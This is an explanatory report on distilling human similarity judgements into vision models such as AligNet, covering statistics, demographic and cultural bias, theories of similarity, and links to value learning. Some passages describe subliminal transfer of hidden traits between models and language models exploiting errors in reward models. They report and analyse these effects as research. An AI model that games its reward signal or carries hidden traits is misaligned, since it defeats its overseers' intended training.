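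One person could judge 400 triplets in about 55 minutes at the pace of the Levels participants, although X-rays would take longer. Fitting a new model of similarity takes far more answers than testing an existing one. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) cites a rule of about 2dn log n triplets for placing n items in d dimensions. For 100 pictures in 20 dimensions, this gives about 18,400, and the more conservative VICE formula gives 195,000. Even 18,400 may be too few. For ten very similar pictures in one dimension, the rule gives 46 triplets, but the researchers planned for at least 20 people with 144 triplets each because they expected noisy answers.

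A second person should judge at least 100 of the triplets, as in the X-ray study, because 60% agreement is hard to interpret unless we know how often people agree with each other. With 100 shared triplets, the interval around the radiologists' 73% agreement ran from 64% to 81%, which was narrow enough to show that the models' agreement was much lower.

The original model, the unaligned control and the aligned student should all answer the same triplets. The comparison between two of them then depends only on the triplets where one is right and the other wrong. If the student alone is right on b triplets and the original alone on c, the margin around their difference is about

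1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Suppose the student agrees with people on 240 of 400 triplets and the original on 224, a difference of 4 percentage points. If only the student agrees with people on 38 triplets and only the original does on 22, the margin of error is 3.8 points, so the improvement is probably real. If those counts are 88 and 72, the difference is still 4 points, but the margin is 6.2 and the result is inconclusive. The AligNet team's significance tests on BAPPS also counted only the answers that had changed.

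| Agreement on the local triplets | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Student below the control, control level with the original | The fit to human answers lost fine distinctions | A stronger identity penalty, or local judgements in the fit |
| Student and control both below the original | The teacher is weak in this domain | Another teacher, or the original model |
| All three near chance, although people agree with each other | The similarities don't reflect what people consider | A new W fitted to judgements from this domain |
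| Student above both others | The human answers carry over | The student, after checking important subgroups |

Without the control, a loss from the teacher and a gain from the human answers can cancel out unnoticed, as they did for DINOv1. Researchers can score the teacher before and after its fit with almost no extra work. If the fit makes the teacher worse on the local triplets, they can correct the fit before distillation, and so before the teacher labels ten million more triplets.

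## Checking whose judgements and biases are passed on

Even if the judgements cover the right items, a student may match some people's judgements better than others'. Bias can come from the choice of participants, from averaging their answers, and from associations the teacher had before it was fitted to the judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people's representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, but AligNet uses one teacher for everyone.

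### Who answered

The THINGS answers come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Hebart and colleagues kept answers from 12,340 workers, including 6,619 women and 4,400 men. The mean age was 36.7, but 5,170 workers gave no age, partly because they weren't asked for it in the first 1.46 million trials. The objects in THINGS also represent American English, so objects that matter mostly outside the United States may be missing, regardless of who answers.

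Participants in Levels had to be aged 18 to 50, fluent in English and not colour-blind. The 473 who were kept had a mean age of 31.8. The attention check changed the sample slightly, removing 16 of the 289 men but only 3 of the 209 women. The participants were online workers, like those in THINGS. A high score on Levels therefore shows that a model agrees with new people who are much like those whose judgements its teacher was fitted to.

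Some datasets can't be used to compare ethnic groups. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* collected odd-one-out answers from workers in the United States and kept data from 3,905 of them, but did not record their race or ethnicity.

Age seems to affect the answers. In *Age-Related Differences in Object-Similarity Judgment*, McKnight (2022) compared about 1.02 million THINGS answers from people aged 25 to 35 with 708,000 from people aged 50 to 60. The SPoSE model describes each object with 49 numbers, and McKnight fitted a weight to each number separately for the two age groups. The weights differed for 23 of the 49 numbers at p < 0.1, while chance alone would produce about five differences.

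| What the number stands for | Weight, ages 25–35 | Weight, ages 50–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal-related | 0.898 | 0.911 |
| Made of metal | 0.972 | 0.996 |
| Food-related | 0.948 | 0.920 |
| Disc-shaped or round | 0.896 | 1.035 |
| Long or thin | 0.898 | 1.041 |

The numbers that matter most for overall similarity, such as those for metal, food and animals, differ little. McKnight suggests that older adults may rely more on visible features such as shape and colour.

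Each weight applies to both objects in a pair, so it enters their similarity squared. Roundness therefore counts 1.035² / 0.896² = 1.33 times as much for the older group. Suppose a plate and a clock share only roundness, a plate and a fork share only their connection with food, and each contributes 1 to the similarity before weighting. If we change only the weight for roundness, the softmax gives these probabilities of keeping each pair together:

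| | Plate–clock | Plate–fork | Clock–fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 25–35 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Ages 50–60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

The younger group's most common odd one out is the clock, and the older group's is the fork. A difference of this size changes the majority answer only when answers to a triplet are closely split. The difference may also not come from ageing, because the two groups grew up at different times, and people who do online tasks at 55 may be unusual for their age.

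McKnight also tested 31 six-year-olds, expecting them to group things more by shared context (a dog and a leash) and less by kind (a dog and a bear). The test used pairs of triplets. One triplet in each pair had a tempting alternative based on shared context, and the other had one based on shared kind. Across 495 pairs, the children departed from the recorded adult answer 99 times on the first type and 79 times on the second. The difference is in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.101).

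Similar differences appear between countries. Le, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-examining cross-cultural similarity judgments using language statistics*, asked people in the United States, China and Vietnam questions such as whether a cow is more closely related to grass or to a chicken. Earlier work had suggested that people in East Asian cultures tend to choose grass, because it shares a context with the cow, while people in Western cultures tend to choose the chicken, because both are animals. The team replicated the difference between the United States and China, but answers from Vietnam fell between the two, so a sample from one East Asian country can't represent the whole region.

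Researchers may also miss cultural differences more easily if they study only words. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) grouped countries by how people draw common concepts, and separately by how they use words. The sketch-based network matched cultural similarity between countries 32% more closely than the word-based one. Drawing is a different task from judging similarity, but the result is a reason to test pictures directly instead of relying on translated word lists.

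People who agree on what a picture shows may still judge it differently. In *Jury Duty* (2026), groups of raters from different cultures saw matched pairs of generated pictures that differed only in a cultural cue. The groups agreed on what the pictures depicted, but their evaluations were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12). Similarity judgements may therefore agree more across cultures for pictures of cups and dogs than for pictures of weddings or people.

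Similarity judgements also vary with expertise, since doctors and novices group patients by different features. The people who supply the judgements for a dataset can therefore have a sensible average age and an even balance of men and women, yet include nobody who judges the way the intended users do.

### What averaging removes

Suppose people are shown a broom, a vacuum cleaner and an oar, and asked which two are most similar. 60% judge by use and pair the broom with the vacuum cleaner, while 40% judge by appearance and pair it with the oar. The soft label is then 0.6 for the first pair, 0.4 for the second and 0 for the vacuum cleaner and oar. These probabilities describe the population correctly but don't describe any individual, because each person always uses the same criterion.

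The same label would fit a population in which everyone is undecided and judges by use 60% of the time. Showing each person two triplets of this kind would distinguish the populations. People in two consistent groups would use the same criterion both times, while undecided people would do so only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. But the teacher learns from one triplet at a time, so it can't distinguish two consistent groups from general indecision.

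A hard label based on the majority answer would discard the minority's answer. The soft label keeps the oar a close second, which could matter in a search that returns several results. But an application that uses only the most similar picture will always choose the vacuum cleaner under either label. On triplets like this one, its average agreement with people would be 60%, made up of 100% for one group and 0% for the other.

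These shares also depend on how many triplets each person answers. THINGS workers could do as many sets of 20 triplets as they liked. If the people who judge by appearance answered three times as many triplets as the others, they would supply 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6) = 67% of the answers, and the majority judgement would switch to theirs. Researchers can prevent this by giving each participant equal total weight, although the answers of people who did only one set would then add more noise.

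It may be simpler to ask about each criterion separately. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* did this with three versions of the triplet task. Participants considered appearance in one version, with size, colour and shape as suggested features, use and function in another, and context in the third. Researchers could fit a separate teacher to each set of answers and choose the one that suits the application.

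Asking separate questions doesn't help if people answer the same question differently. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to fit each person individually. They used data from eight people who had seen thousands of photographs in a brain scanner and also arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity in a session of up to 45 minutes.

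The team started with DreamSim, which represents each picture with 1,792 numbers and was trained on many people's judgements. They kept DreamSim frozen and learned one weight per number for each person, so that the similarity of pictures i and j for person k is

S_k(i, j) = cos(w_k ⊙ e_i, w_k ⊙ e_j).

Here e_i is DreamSim's list for picture i, w_k is the person's list of weights, and ⊙ multiplies the matching entries. A penalty kept the weights close to 1. Each fit used 80 of the photographs, and the test used only pairs from the other 20. The correlation with a person's own judgements rose from an average of 0.245 for the population version to 0.314 for the personalised one, and it rose for all eight people.

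Chong and colleagues then used both versions as teachers. For each person, they fine-tuned a model that predicts brain responses to pictures, so that it predicted similar responses to pictures DreamSim rated as similar. As in AligNet, the teachers labelled many more pictures than people had judged, in this case about 9,000 per person. The last column of the table reports a test of whether people with similar judgements also have similar models.

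| | Match with the person's own judgements | Match with the pattern of differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, population | 0.245 | same model for everyone |
| DreamSim, personalised | 0.314 | 0.766 |
| Brain model, original | 0.192 | −0.026 |
| Brain model, population teacher | 0.287 | −0.099 |
| Brain model, personalised teacher | 0.377 | 0.508 |

The population teacher raised the brain models' match by 0.095, and personalisation added another 0.090, so almost half the gain came from personalisation. Only the personalised versions captured how people differed. Training a model on averaged judgements can therefore improve its match to every person without capturing the differences between them.

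Some of the gain from personalisation may not come from capturing individual taste, though. DreamSim learned from choices between generated pictures, so reweighting it may have adapted it to photographs or to the arrangement task in ways that would improve the fit for anyone. Comparing each person's version with one reweighted to the other seven people's arrangements would separate this effect from individual taste. The personalised brain models also lost 9.2% of their accuracy at predicting brain responses, compared with 7.1% with the population teacher. All these averages are rough because they come from eight people.

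Still, 100 photographs per person were enough to produce a measurable gain. A similar approach could give each group of users its own weights on top of a shared teacher, which should take far fewer answers than fitting a whole W for each group.

### What the teacher brings with it

The AligNet teacher learned from pictures and text collected from the web before anyone fitted it to THINGS. If the web often pairs women with kitchens, the model may place pictures of women closer to kitchens than it places pictures of men. Whether this association remains after the fit depends on whether changing it helps W match the human answers.

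Suppose the toy model has a number that is high for both women and kitchens and contributes 1 to their similarity. If no THINGS answer depends on this number, the identity penalty gives it a weight of 1.15, as it did for curly fur, and the contribution becomes 1.15² = 1.32. The penalty preserves the full association because it applies to stereotypes and useful detail in the same way.

THINGS contains little data that could correct such associations. Its objects include "baby", "boy" and "face", so the fitted model learns how people compare pictures of humans with pictures of objects. But if 20 of the 1,854 objects showed people, only about 5 of the 4.7 million answers would compare three pictures of people. Fitting could also strengthen an association if it shares a direction with a distinction that helps predict the answers, such as the difference between living and non-living things.

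Image–text models have social biases. In 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues, who developed CLIP, tested it on portraits with several non-human labels, such as "animal", among the options. CLIP chose one of these labels for about 14% of the pictures of Black people, and for less than 8% of the pictures of every other racial group. AligNet's teacher is based on SigLIP rather than CLIP, but SigLIP learned from web images and text in a similar way, so it may make similar errors.

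The language of the training text may matter too. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared descriptions of pictures by models exposed mainly to Japanese or to English. It reports cultural biases in how the models interpret images, similar to the known tendency of Japanese viewers to attend more to context and of Western viewers to focus on single objects. This evidence comes from descriptions, and the models may differ less in which images they represent as similar.

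Human judgements of faces can introduce bias as well as correct it, because people readily infer character from appearance. Marín-Llobet plans to compare CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 with human social perception in a project called *ALIGN*, which has no results yet. Marín-Llobet treats recognising demographic categories as a competence and over-generalising about traits as a shared bias that researchers should never try to maximise, but a single score for agreement with people would reward both.

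The unaligned-teacher control isn't enough to detect these inherited associations, because its students copy the same SigLIP model. Researchers would also have to measure the bias in the original student.

### Subliminal learning

A student can sometimes acquire a trait from labels that have no apparent connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned the original model, as the student, on those numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

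The main condition is that the teacher and student start from the same model or very closely matched ones. The effect mostly disappeared when their base models differed. The student also had to be trained on the data, because showing it the same examples in a prompt didn't work.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on b alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b by 0.2, which also raises a + b by 0.2. A student with the same starting weights, trained to match the teacher's a + b, will raise both weights by 0.1, so its preference for owls rises too. If a different student writes numbers using a and a third weight c, it can match the teacher without changing b.

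Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for a small training step. With a squared-error loss, the argument is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs depend on the weights at the shared starting point. The student's first step is then proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with Δ is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

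So the student's step can't move against the teacher's change, whatever inputs the labels describe. The argument fails if the models start from different weights, because Δ then has no corresponding meaning in the student.

Most of AligNet's students don't meet this condition. DINOv2, CapPa and the ImageNet classifiers were pretrained differently from the teacher, and SigLIP ViT-B, which shares the teacher's training data, differs in size and therefore in weights. Only SigLIP-So400m does, in the experiment that fine-tuned it on labels from its own fitted version. That student already had all of SigLIP's associations, so it could learn at most what W had added.

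Teacher and student could easily share their starting weights in other projects. This would happen if Garcia and Isik used their tuned video model to label more clips, as they suggest, and trained a fresh copy of the same original model on the labels. The student might then acquire an unwanted trait from the teacher even if every clip related to that trait were removed. Cloud and colleagues tested language models and a small classifier of handwritten digits, but did not test training on similarity labels, so the size of the effect here is unknown.

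In AligNet, the teacher's biases are more likely to reach the student directly through the labels. If the teacher rates a woman and a kitchen as similar, the label for that triplet trains the student to do the same. This happens whatever model the student starts from, but researchers can find the problem by inspecting the labels.

### Checks on participants, triplets and teachers

Before training any model, researchers can check whether groups of participants judge similarity differently. They give two groups the same triplets and test how well one group's majority answers predict the answers of individuals in each group. When they predict someone in the same group, they leave that person's answers out of the majority. Each majority should come from the same number of people, because majorities from larger groups are more stable. If the predictions are equally accurate for both groups, training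 a separate teacher for each would probably add little.

Researchers should compare a model's agreement with each group to that group's own noise ceiling. Suppose a student agrees with younger people on 66% of triplets and with older people on 62%. If the ceilings are 67% and 63%, older people's judgements are less consistent, and the student is one percentage point below the ceiling for both groups. If both ceilings are 67%, the student matches older people's judgements less well than it could. To report results this way, researchers have to ask participants for their age, country, language and relevant expertise at the start.

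Triplets with people in the photographs need a separate audit, even when the dataset's categories are objects, because people often appear in the background. If one photograph in six showed a person, 42% of random triplets would contain at least one such photograph, and in about 46,000 of ten million triplets all three photographs would show a person. A person detector could find most of these triplets, and researchers could inspect a sample by hand.

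Researchers could also adapt the matched pictures from *Jury Duty* by generating images of a man and a woman with the same pose, clothing and lighting, and putting each in a triplet with a kitchen and a workshop. If the teacher pairs the woman with the kitchen with a probability of 0.55, but the man with the kitchen with a probability of only 0.35, the change of person accounts for the difference of 0.20. Running the test before and after fitting the teacher would show whether the human answers reduced or increased this difference. Researchers could then remove the affected triplets or give both versions the same label.

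Repeating the distillation with a second teacher tests for associations that an audit didn't anticipate. DINOv2 is useful here because it learned without captions, and after a linear fit it matches human choices on THINGS almost as often as SigLIP-So400m does. If the same student associates women with kitchens after learning from SigLIP but not from DINOv2, the association probably came from SigLIP. If it appears with both teachers, it could come from the human answers, the student's own pretraining, or patterns that both teachers learned from their images. Triplets on which the two teachers disagree strongly are also good candidates for new human judgements, preferably from the people who will use the model.

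## Deciding whether human similarity is the right target

Human similarity judgements can be the wrong training target even when a model matches them closely, across the right items and for the right users. People judge similarity differently depending on the purpose of the comparison, and for some tasks their judgements are a poor guide. Some researchers also hope that human-like representations will make AI systems safer, which is a much stronger claim than that they will improve image search.

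### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar tells us little unless we know in what respect they are similar. In his example, a bystander at an airport may compare bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Each comparison is reasonable, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and for what purpose.

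Counting shared properties alone doesn't show how similar two objects are. If any set of objects counts as a property, then every pair among n objects shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, one for each set that contains both. A lizard then has as much in common with a leaf as with a dog. The count is informative only if some properties matter more than others, and which ones matter depends on the purpose.

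Similarity can still be useful, because people with the same purpose often weigh properties in similar ways. But participants in THINGS judged similarity without a stated purpose, so the weights a teacher learns from them may suit a general photo search better than they suit a pilot.

### Patterns that fixed points can't reproduce

A fixed embedding gives each picture one point and each pair one similarity. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) questioned whether points in a space can describe human similarity judgements.

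Tversky asked 69 students which of two phrases they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two groups of 77 students then rated 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. Ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first. The asymmetry also appeared in a task with briefly flashed letters. People mistook a simpler letter for a standard that contained it, such as F for E, 17.1% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 12.4% of the time.

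Tversky explained this with the contrast model, which describes each object by a set of features:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

The first term measures the features that a and b share, the second measures those that only a has, and the third measures those that only b has. The function f gives more weight to prominent features. When people are asked how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose the shared features of North Korea and China measure 5, North Korea's own features 2 and China's own features 6, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 1 − 1.2 = 2.8, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.4 = 1.6.

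Dot products and cosines can't produce this asymmetry, because they give the same result in either order. This hardly matters for THINGS, because an odd-one-out question has no direction, and the contrast model itself predicts symmetry when α equals β. It could matter more in a search, where the user asks which pictures are like a given one.

In another of Tversky's examples, from the 1970s, Jamaica was similar to Cuba in location and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. This is hard to represent with distances, because two short distances limit how long the third can be. Cosine similarity has a comparable limit. If Jamaica and Cuba have a cosine of 0.9, and so do Cuba and Russia, the cosine of Jamaica and Russia must be at least 0.62. Dot products have no such limit. If Jamaica is at (1, 0), Cuba at (3, 3) and Russia at (0, 1), the dot product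 is 3 for Jamaica and Cuba, 3 for Cuba and Russia, and 0 for Jamaica and Russia. The example is therefore a weak objection to AligNet, whose triplet scores use dot products.

The harder problem is that similarity judgements depend on context. Tversky showed people a neutral face and asked which of three others was most like it. One frowned, one smiled, and the third either smiled or frowned. People chose the frowning face more often when the third face smiled, and the smiling face more often when it frowned. The shifts were large, at 32 and 38 percentage points, but only 50 people took part. Tversky argued that the third face changes how people group the set, and so changes which features count.

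A simpler explanation is that people differ in which faces they find similar. Suppose half of people always find a frown closer to a neutral face, and half always find a smile closer. If the options are two smiling faces and one frowning face, the second group splits its choices, so the frowning face gets 50% and each smiling face gets 25%. With two frowning faces and one smiling face, the smiling face gets 50% and each frowning face gets 25%, even though nobody's sense of similarity has changed.

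Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, separated the two explanations by also asking people to rank all three options, because split choices don't affect a ranking. They repeated the faces study and a similar one with countries, each with Dutch students and with American online workers. The average effect on choices was 4.75 percentage points. In the rankings, one sample of online workers still showed an effect of 17.5 points, but the effect across all four samples was close to zero. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that overall effect as 0.41 points and classes the replication as mixed.

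The evidence that an extra item changes how alike two others seem is weak, at least in this design. But even the simpler explanation is a problem for a single fixed embedding. If a softmax turns fixed similarities into choices, the ratio of choices between the original frowning and smiling faces stays the same whatever third face is added. In the example, that ratio changes from 2:1 to 1:2. One average embedding can't reproduce this change, though several fixed embeddings, one for each group of people, could.

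The replication also doesn't address Goodman's objection, because his pilot and passenger see the same bags but have different purposes. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky offered a reply in 1986. As Born and colleagues describe his result, distances can match human judgements very well if each dimension gets a weight that depends on the context. The pilot and the passenger can then share one set of points, with nearly all the weight on heaviness for the pilot and on destination for the passenger.

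| Pattern in people's judgements | Fixed points, cosines | Fixed points, dot products | Weights that depend on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica is like Cuba and Cuba is like Russia, but Jamaica is not like Russia | Within limits | Yes | Yes |
| North Korea is more like China than China is like North Korea | No | No | Only if reversing the question changes the weights |
| The same pair is more alike for one purpose than for another | No | No | Yes |

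### Letting a context image set the weights

Muttenthaler and colleagues list the lack of context first among AligNet's limitations. Born and colleagues tried to add context with triplets they built from ImageNet-HSJ, in which the query image serves as the context. They dropped triplets with two pictures from the same ImageNet class because these would have been too easy, and kept about 1 million for training and 126,000 each for validation and testing.

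Their model first applies a fixed W and b to each picture, as AligNet's teacher does, and scales the result to length 1. It then computes the similarity of pictures i and j in context c as

s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j, with A_c = B_cᵀ B_c.

A single-layer network computes B_c from the context image. B_c has only 16 or 32 rows, so it picks out a few directions that matter in that context. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary cosine. The loss is the usual hard loss on people's choices plus penalties that keep A_c and W close to the identity.

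A toy model of the horse-drawn cart, dog and canoe example has one number for animals and one for vehicles. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1), and the cart, which shows both a horse and a vehicle, is (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the similarity scores are 0.8 for cart and canoe, 0.6 for cart and dog, and 0 for dog and canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If adding a deer as context multiplies the animal number's contribution by 1.5 and halves the vehicle number's, the score for cart and canoe drops to 0.4 and the score for cart and dog rises to 0.9, so the canoe becomes the odd one out, as it was for people. The softmax probability of rejecting the canoe rises from 0.36 to 0.50.

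The table gives the percentage of test triplets on which each model matched the human choice. "Fixed fit" uses W and b without the context matrix.

| | No fitting | Fixed fit | With context | Relative gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 11.2% |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 | 14.9% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 | 17.4% |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 15.0% |
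| ViT-B, original | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 | 17.1% |
| ViT-B, AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 | 14.8% |

The improvement of up to 15% reported in the paper's abstract is relative. For the AligNet version of SigLIP, it is a rise from 59.5% to 68.5%, or 9 percentage points. Two of the original models gained more than 15%. The paper's separate statistical analysis gives slightly different gains for three of the six models, such as 8.1 points instead of 6.7 for the original DINOv2, but every gain is far larger than its margin of error.

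After AligNet, refitting a fixed W to these judgements adds only 0.6 to 2.4 points, while context adds about 9. AligNet seems to have captured most of what a fixed W can offer here, even though its human answers came from different people and were about different pictures. AligNet also improves ViT-B more than context does, since the AligNet version scores 57.9% with no further fitting and the original scores 53.9% with context.

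It is less clear how much of the gain reflects a change in how the model measures similarity. People in ImageNet-HSJ chose the two pictures most like the deer, but never compared the cart with the dog. Born and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the chosen pair are similar to each other. A model could therefore do well by rejecting whichever picture is least like the query.

The context matrix can learn this rule. If B_c has a single row equal to the context image's vector c, the similarity of i and j becomes (c·x_i)(c·x_j), the product of their similarities to the context image. When these similarities are all positive, the two pictures closest to the context image have the highest product. Born and colleagues compare their model only with models that ignore the context image, so the table doesn't show whether their model uses this shortcut or really reweights features. Scoring the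 simple rule on the same triplets would help distinguish the two. A stronger test would be to ask people for the odd one out directly, with and without a context picture on the screen.

The room for improvement is also hard to estimate, because only one person judged each trial. To estimate a ceiling, Born and colleagues pool trials whose pictures come from the same classes, find the share of answers in each group that match the most common one, and average these shares. With few answers per group, this average is too high. For example, if three answers are equally likely, groups of two answers will give an average share of 67%, although no model could predict more than 33% of the answers.

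Even so, the results support using context when an application provides it, such as the query in a search. A fixed embedding remains the practical choice for a catalogue or a general-purpose classifier, since neither has an obvious context image.

### When people are a poor guide

A model that matches human judgement more closely, with or without context, also reproduces its mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement contains flaws and contradictions, and that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable in a technical system. They leave open the question of how to learn from human knowledge without its imperfections.

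Averaging over many people removes some errors but not the ones that most people share. Someone asked to pick the odd one out of a whale, a shark and a hippopotamus might well choose the hippopotamus, although it is more closely related to the whale than the shark is. This is the wrong answer for a model meant to predict genetic similarity, and asking more people wouldn't correct it.

Chest X-rays are a more practical case. Radiologists can often classify them at a glance, while medical students can only guess. Suppose two of the X-rays in a triplet show the same small nodule, and a model already gives that pair a probability of 0.70 of being the most similar. If lay people can't see the nodule and answer at random, the soft label gives each pair a probability of one third. Training then lowers the similarity of the two scans with nodules, because an even label has the same effect on the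 loss whether people judged all three pairs equally alike or couldn't tell.

Measuring human agreement detects random answers, but not cases where lay people agree because they are all judging by something irrelevant, such as the brightness of a scan. Researchers could leave out triplets on which people agree no more often than expected by chance, but they would need a specialist or an outside result to find these shared mistakes.

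It matters whether a task has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A biopsy can show whether a nodule was cancer, so a diagnostic model should be trained and tested on results like that, and human similarity judgements are useful only if they make its diagnoses more accurate. If the aim is to find pictures that users will consider alike, their judgement is the standard. Many applications need both. A bird guide should identify the species correctly, but it might also list the species it could be confused with, based on what looks similar to a beginner.

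### Learning human values from few examples

The safety argument starts with a household robot that has to learn what its owner considers harmful, preferably without trying every harmful action first. If the owner scolds it for stealing sweets, it should also avoid stealing a purse. It can do this only if it represents the two actions as similar.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, make this argument precise with Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts the value of a new action from the values of similar ones. The prediction is

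ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y holds the ratings so far, K the similarities among the rated actions, and K* their similarities to the new ones. Suppose that people have rated two actions −20 and −40, with 0 as neutral. If the two actions have a similarity of c to each other and g to the new action, the prediction is g(−20 − 40) / (1 + c). With g = 0.6 and c = 0.5, this gives −24.

A robot that puts g at 0.3 instead would predict −12 and treat the new action as half as bad. The same error of 0.3 in c matters less, since c = 0.2 gives −30. Errors in the similarities between familiar and unfamiliar actions therefore matter more.

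However, this derivation measures error against the predictions of a learner with the teacher's similarities. It doesn't show that those predictions match what people value. That depends on whether people tend to give similar ratings to actions they consider similar, and only an experiment can establish whether they do.

Wynn and colleagues first ran simulations in which a program repeatedly chose one of ten actions, drawn from a set of 50, and received a reward based on the action's moral score. The program used a table of similarities between the actions, which the researchers corrupted by different amounts in more than 2,300 runs. The worse the table matched the true one, the lower the rewards and the more often the program chose immoral actions. Below a certain level of agreement, the program did worse than a standard learner that used no similarities. But the researchers calculated the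 true similarities from the moral scores, so a perfect table already contained much of what the program had to learn.

The next experiment avoids this by using real judgements. The team rewrote 50 situations from ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios, as short actions such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." People rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100 and, separately, the similarity of pairs of actions. The learning program used similarity tables from sixteen embedding models and four versions of GPT. For each table, the team trained the program on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, then tested it on the other 25 without further learning. They repeated this 100 times per model.

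Models whose similarities agreed better with people's led to higher average morality scores and fewer immoral actions, both during learning and on the new actions. As the theory predicted, agreement on the similarities between old and new actions mattered more than agreement on those among the old ones. The team then had 20 people rate the same actions on ten qualities, including honesty and fairness, and found much the same pattern. The exception was difficulty, where closer agreement didn't significantly help with new actions, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

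In a control experiment, the reward was the number of characters in the action's description. Human similarities were not the best choice for learning this reward, so they don't help with every task.

The evidence is encouraging but indirect. A model with more human-like similarities may also understand sentences better in general, which could explain its results on both measures. Comparing 20 existing models can't separate the effect of similarity from that of general ability. An AligNet-style experiment could, by testing one language model before similarity training, after it, and after the same training with an unaligned teacher. The task also allows a lot of feedback. With 1,000 steps for 25 actions, the program can try each action 40 times on average, while Wynn and colleagues want systems that don't need hundreds of rounds of feedback. The raters were also English-speaking internet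 users in the United States, whose average ratings may not match a particular owner's values.

### Shared categories, different goals

Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful for learning values but not sufficient. Their own formula shows why. If every rating in y changes sign, every prediction changes sign too:

K*ᵀ K⁻¹ (−y) = −ŷ.

A robot punished for stealing sweets predicts −24 for the new action, while a robot with the same human-like similarities that was rewarded for stealing sweets predicts +24. The second robot learns the opposite values from the same number of examples, because the values come from the ratings and the similarities only determine how far they generalize.

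The reply to the safety argument is therefore correct but incomplete. A system can sort actions into theft, fraud and kindness exactly as people do and still pursue goals that people would reject. A swindler, for example, needs to understand what the victim trusts and fears. Better representations could make a well-trained system safer, but they could also make a system with bad goals more capable.

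Representations still matter for safety, though. Feedback meant to discourage stealing won't do so if the system groups the sweets with other small coloured objects instead of with other people's property. Human-like similarities address this kind of misunderstanding, but not the risks from a system that understands the feedback and has other aims, or from one whose owner wants it to steal. Evidence about those risks has to come from what a system does, particularly when its goals and instructions diverge.

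### The comparison with reward models

Reward models face the same shortage of human answers as AligNet. Developers of language models collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and use it to score many more answers than people could read. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

p(A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

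where r is the reward. This is the same softmax that AligNet's teacher uses, but with two rewards in place of three similarities.

The resemblance predates both methods. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) point out that early research on similarity and on decisions each assumed a single common scale, psychological distance for similarity and utility for decisions. Experiments soon showed the limits of this assumption in both fields. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related objection to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from behaviour. It argues that human values have a hierarchical structure, most of which is lost when each outcome is reduced to a single number. The experiments by Wynn and colleagues are open to the same objection, because they taught each of the ten qualities separately and never required a trade-off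 between, say, honesty and fairness.

The comparison no longer holds after the fit. Training with a reward model pushes a language model towards higher scores, and it can find answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point. Choosing the highest-scoring answer then selects one that is overrated by about 2.5 points on average, and searching through more answers increases this error.

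Training doesn't reward an AligNet student for finding new mistakes in the teacher, because the triplets are fixed in advance and the soft loss penalises the student for overshooting the teacher's probabilities. The student does copy the teacher's mistakes, which is still a problem.

A reward model rates an answer as better or worse, whereas AligNet's teacher estimates similarity, which doesn't favour any outcome over another. A reward model also normally receives the user's request, so it can apply different standards to a poem and a tax question. AligNet's teacher has no such context. These differences make the teacher less suitable for teaching a system what to do, but they also make its errors less dangerous.

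That safety depends on how people use the model. If developers trained an image generator to make pictures that a similarity model scores as close to a reference, the generator could exploit errors in the score, just as a language model can exploit errors in a reward model. The developers would then need new human judgements of the generated pictures, because the original test triplets contain nothing like them.
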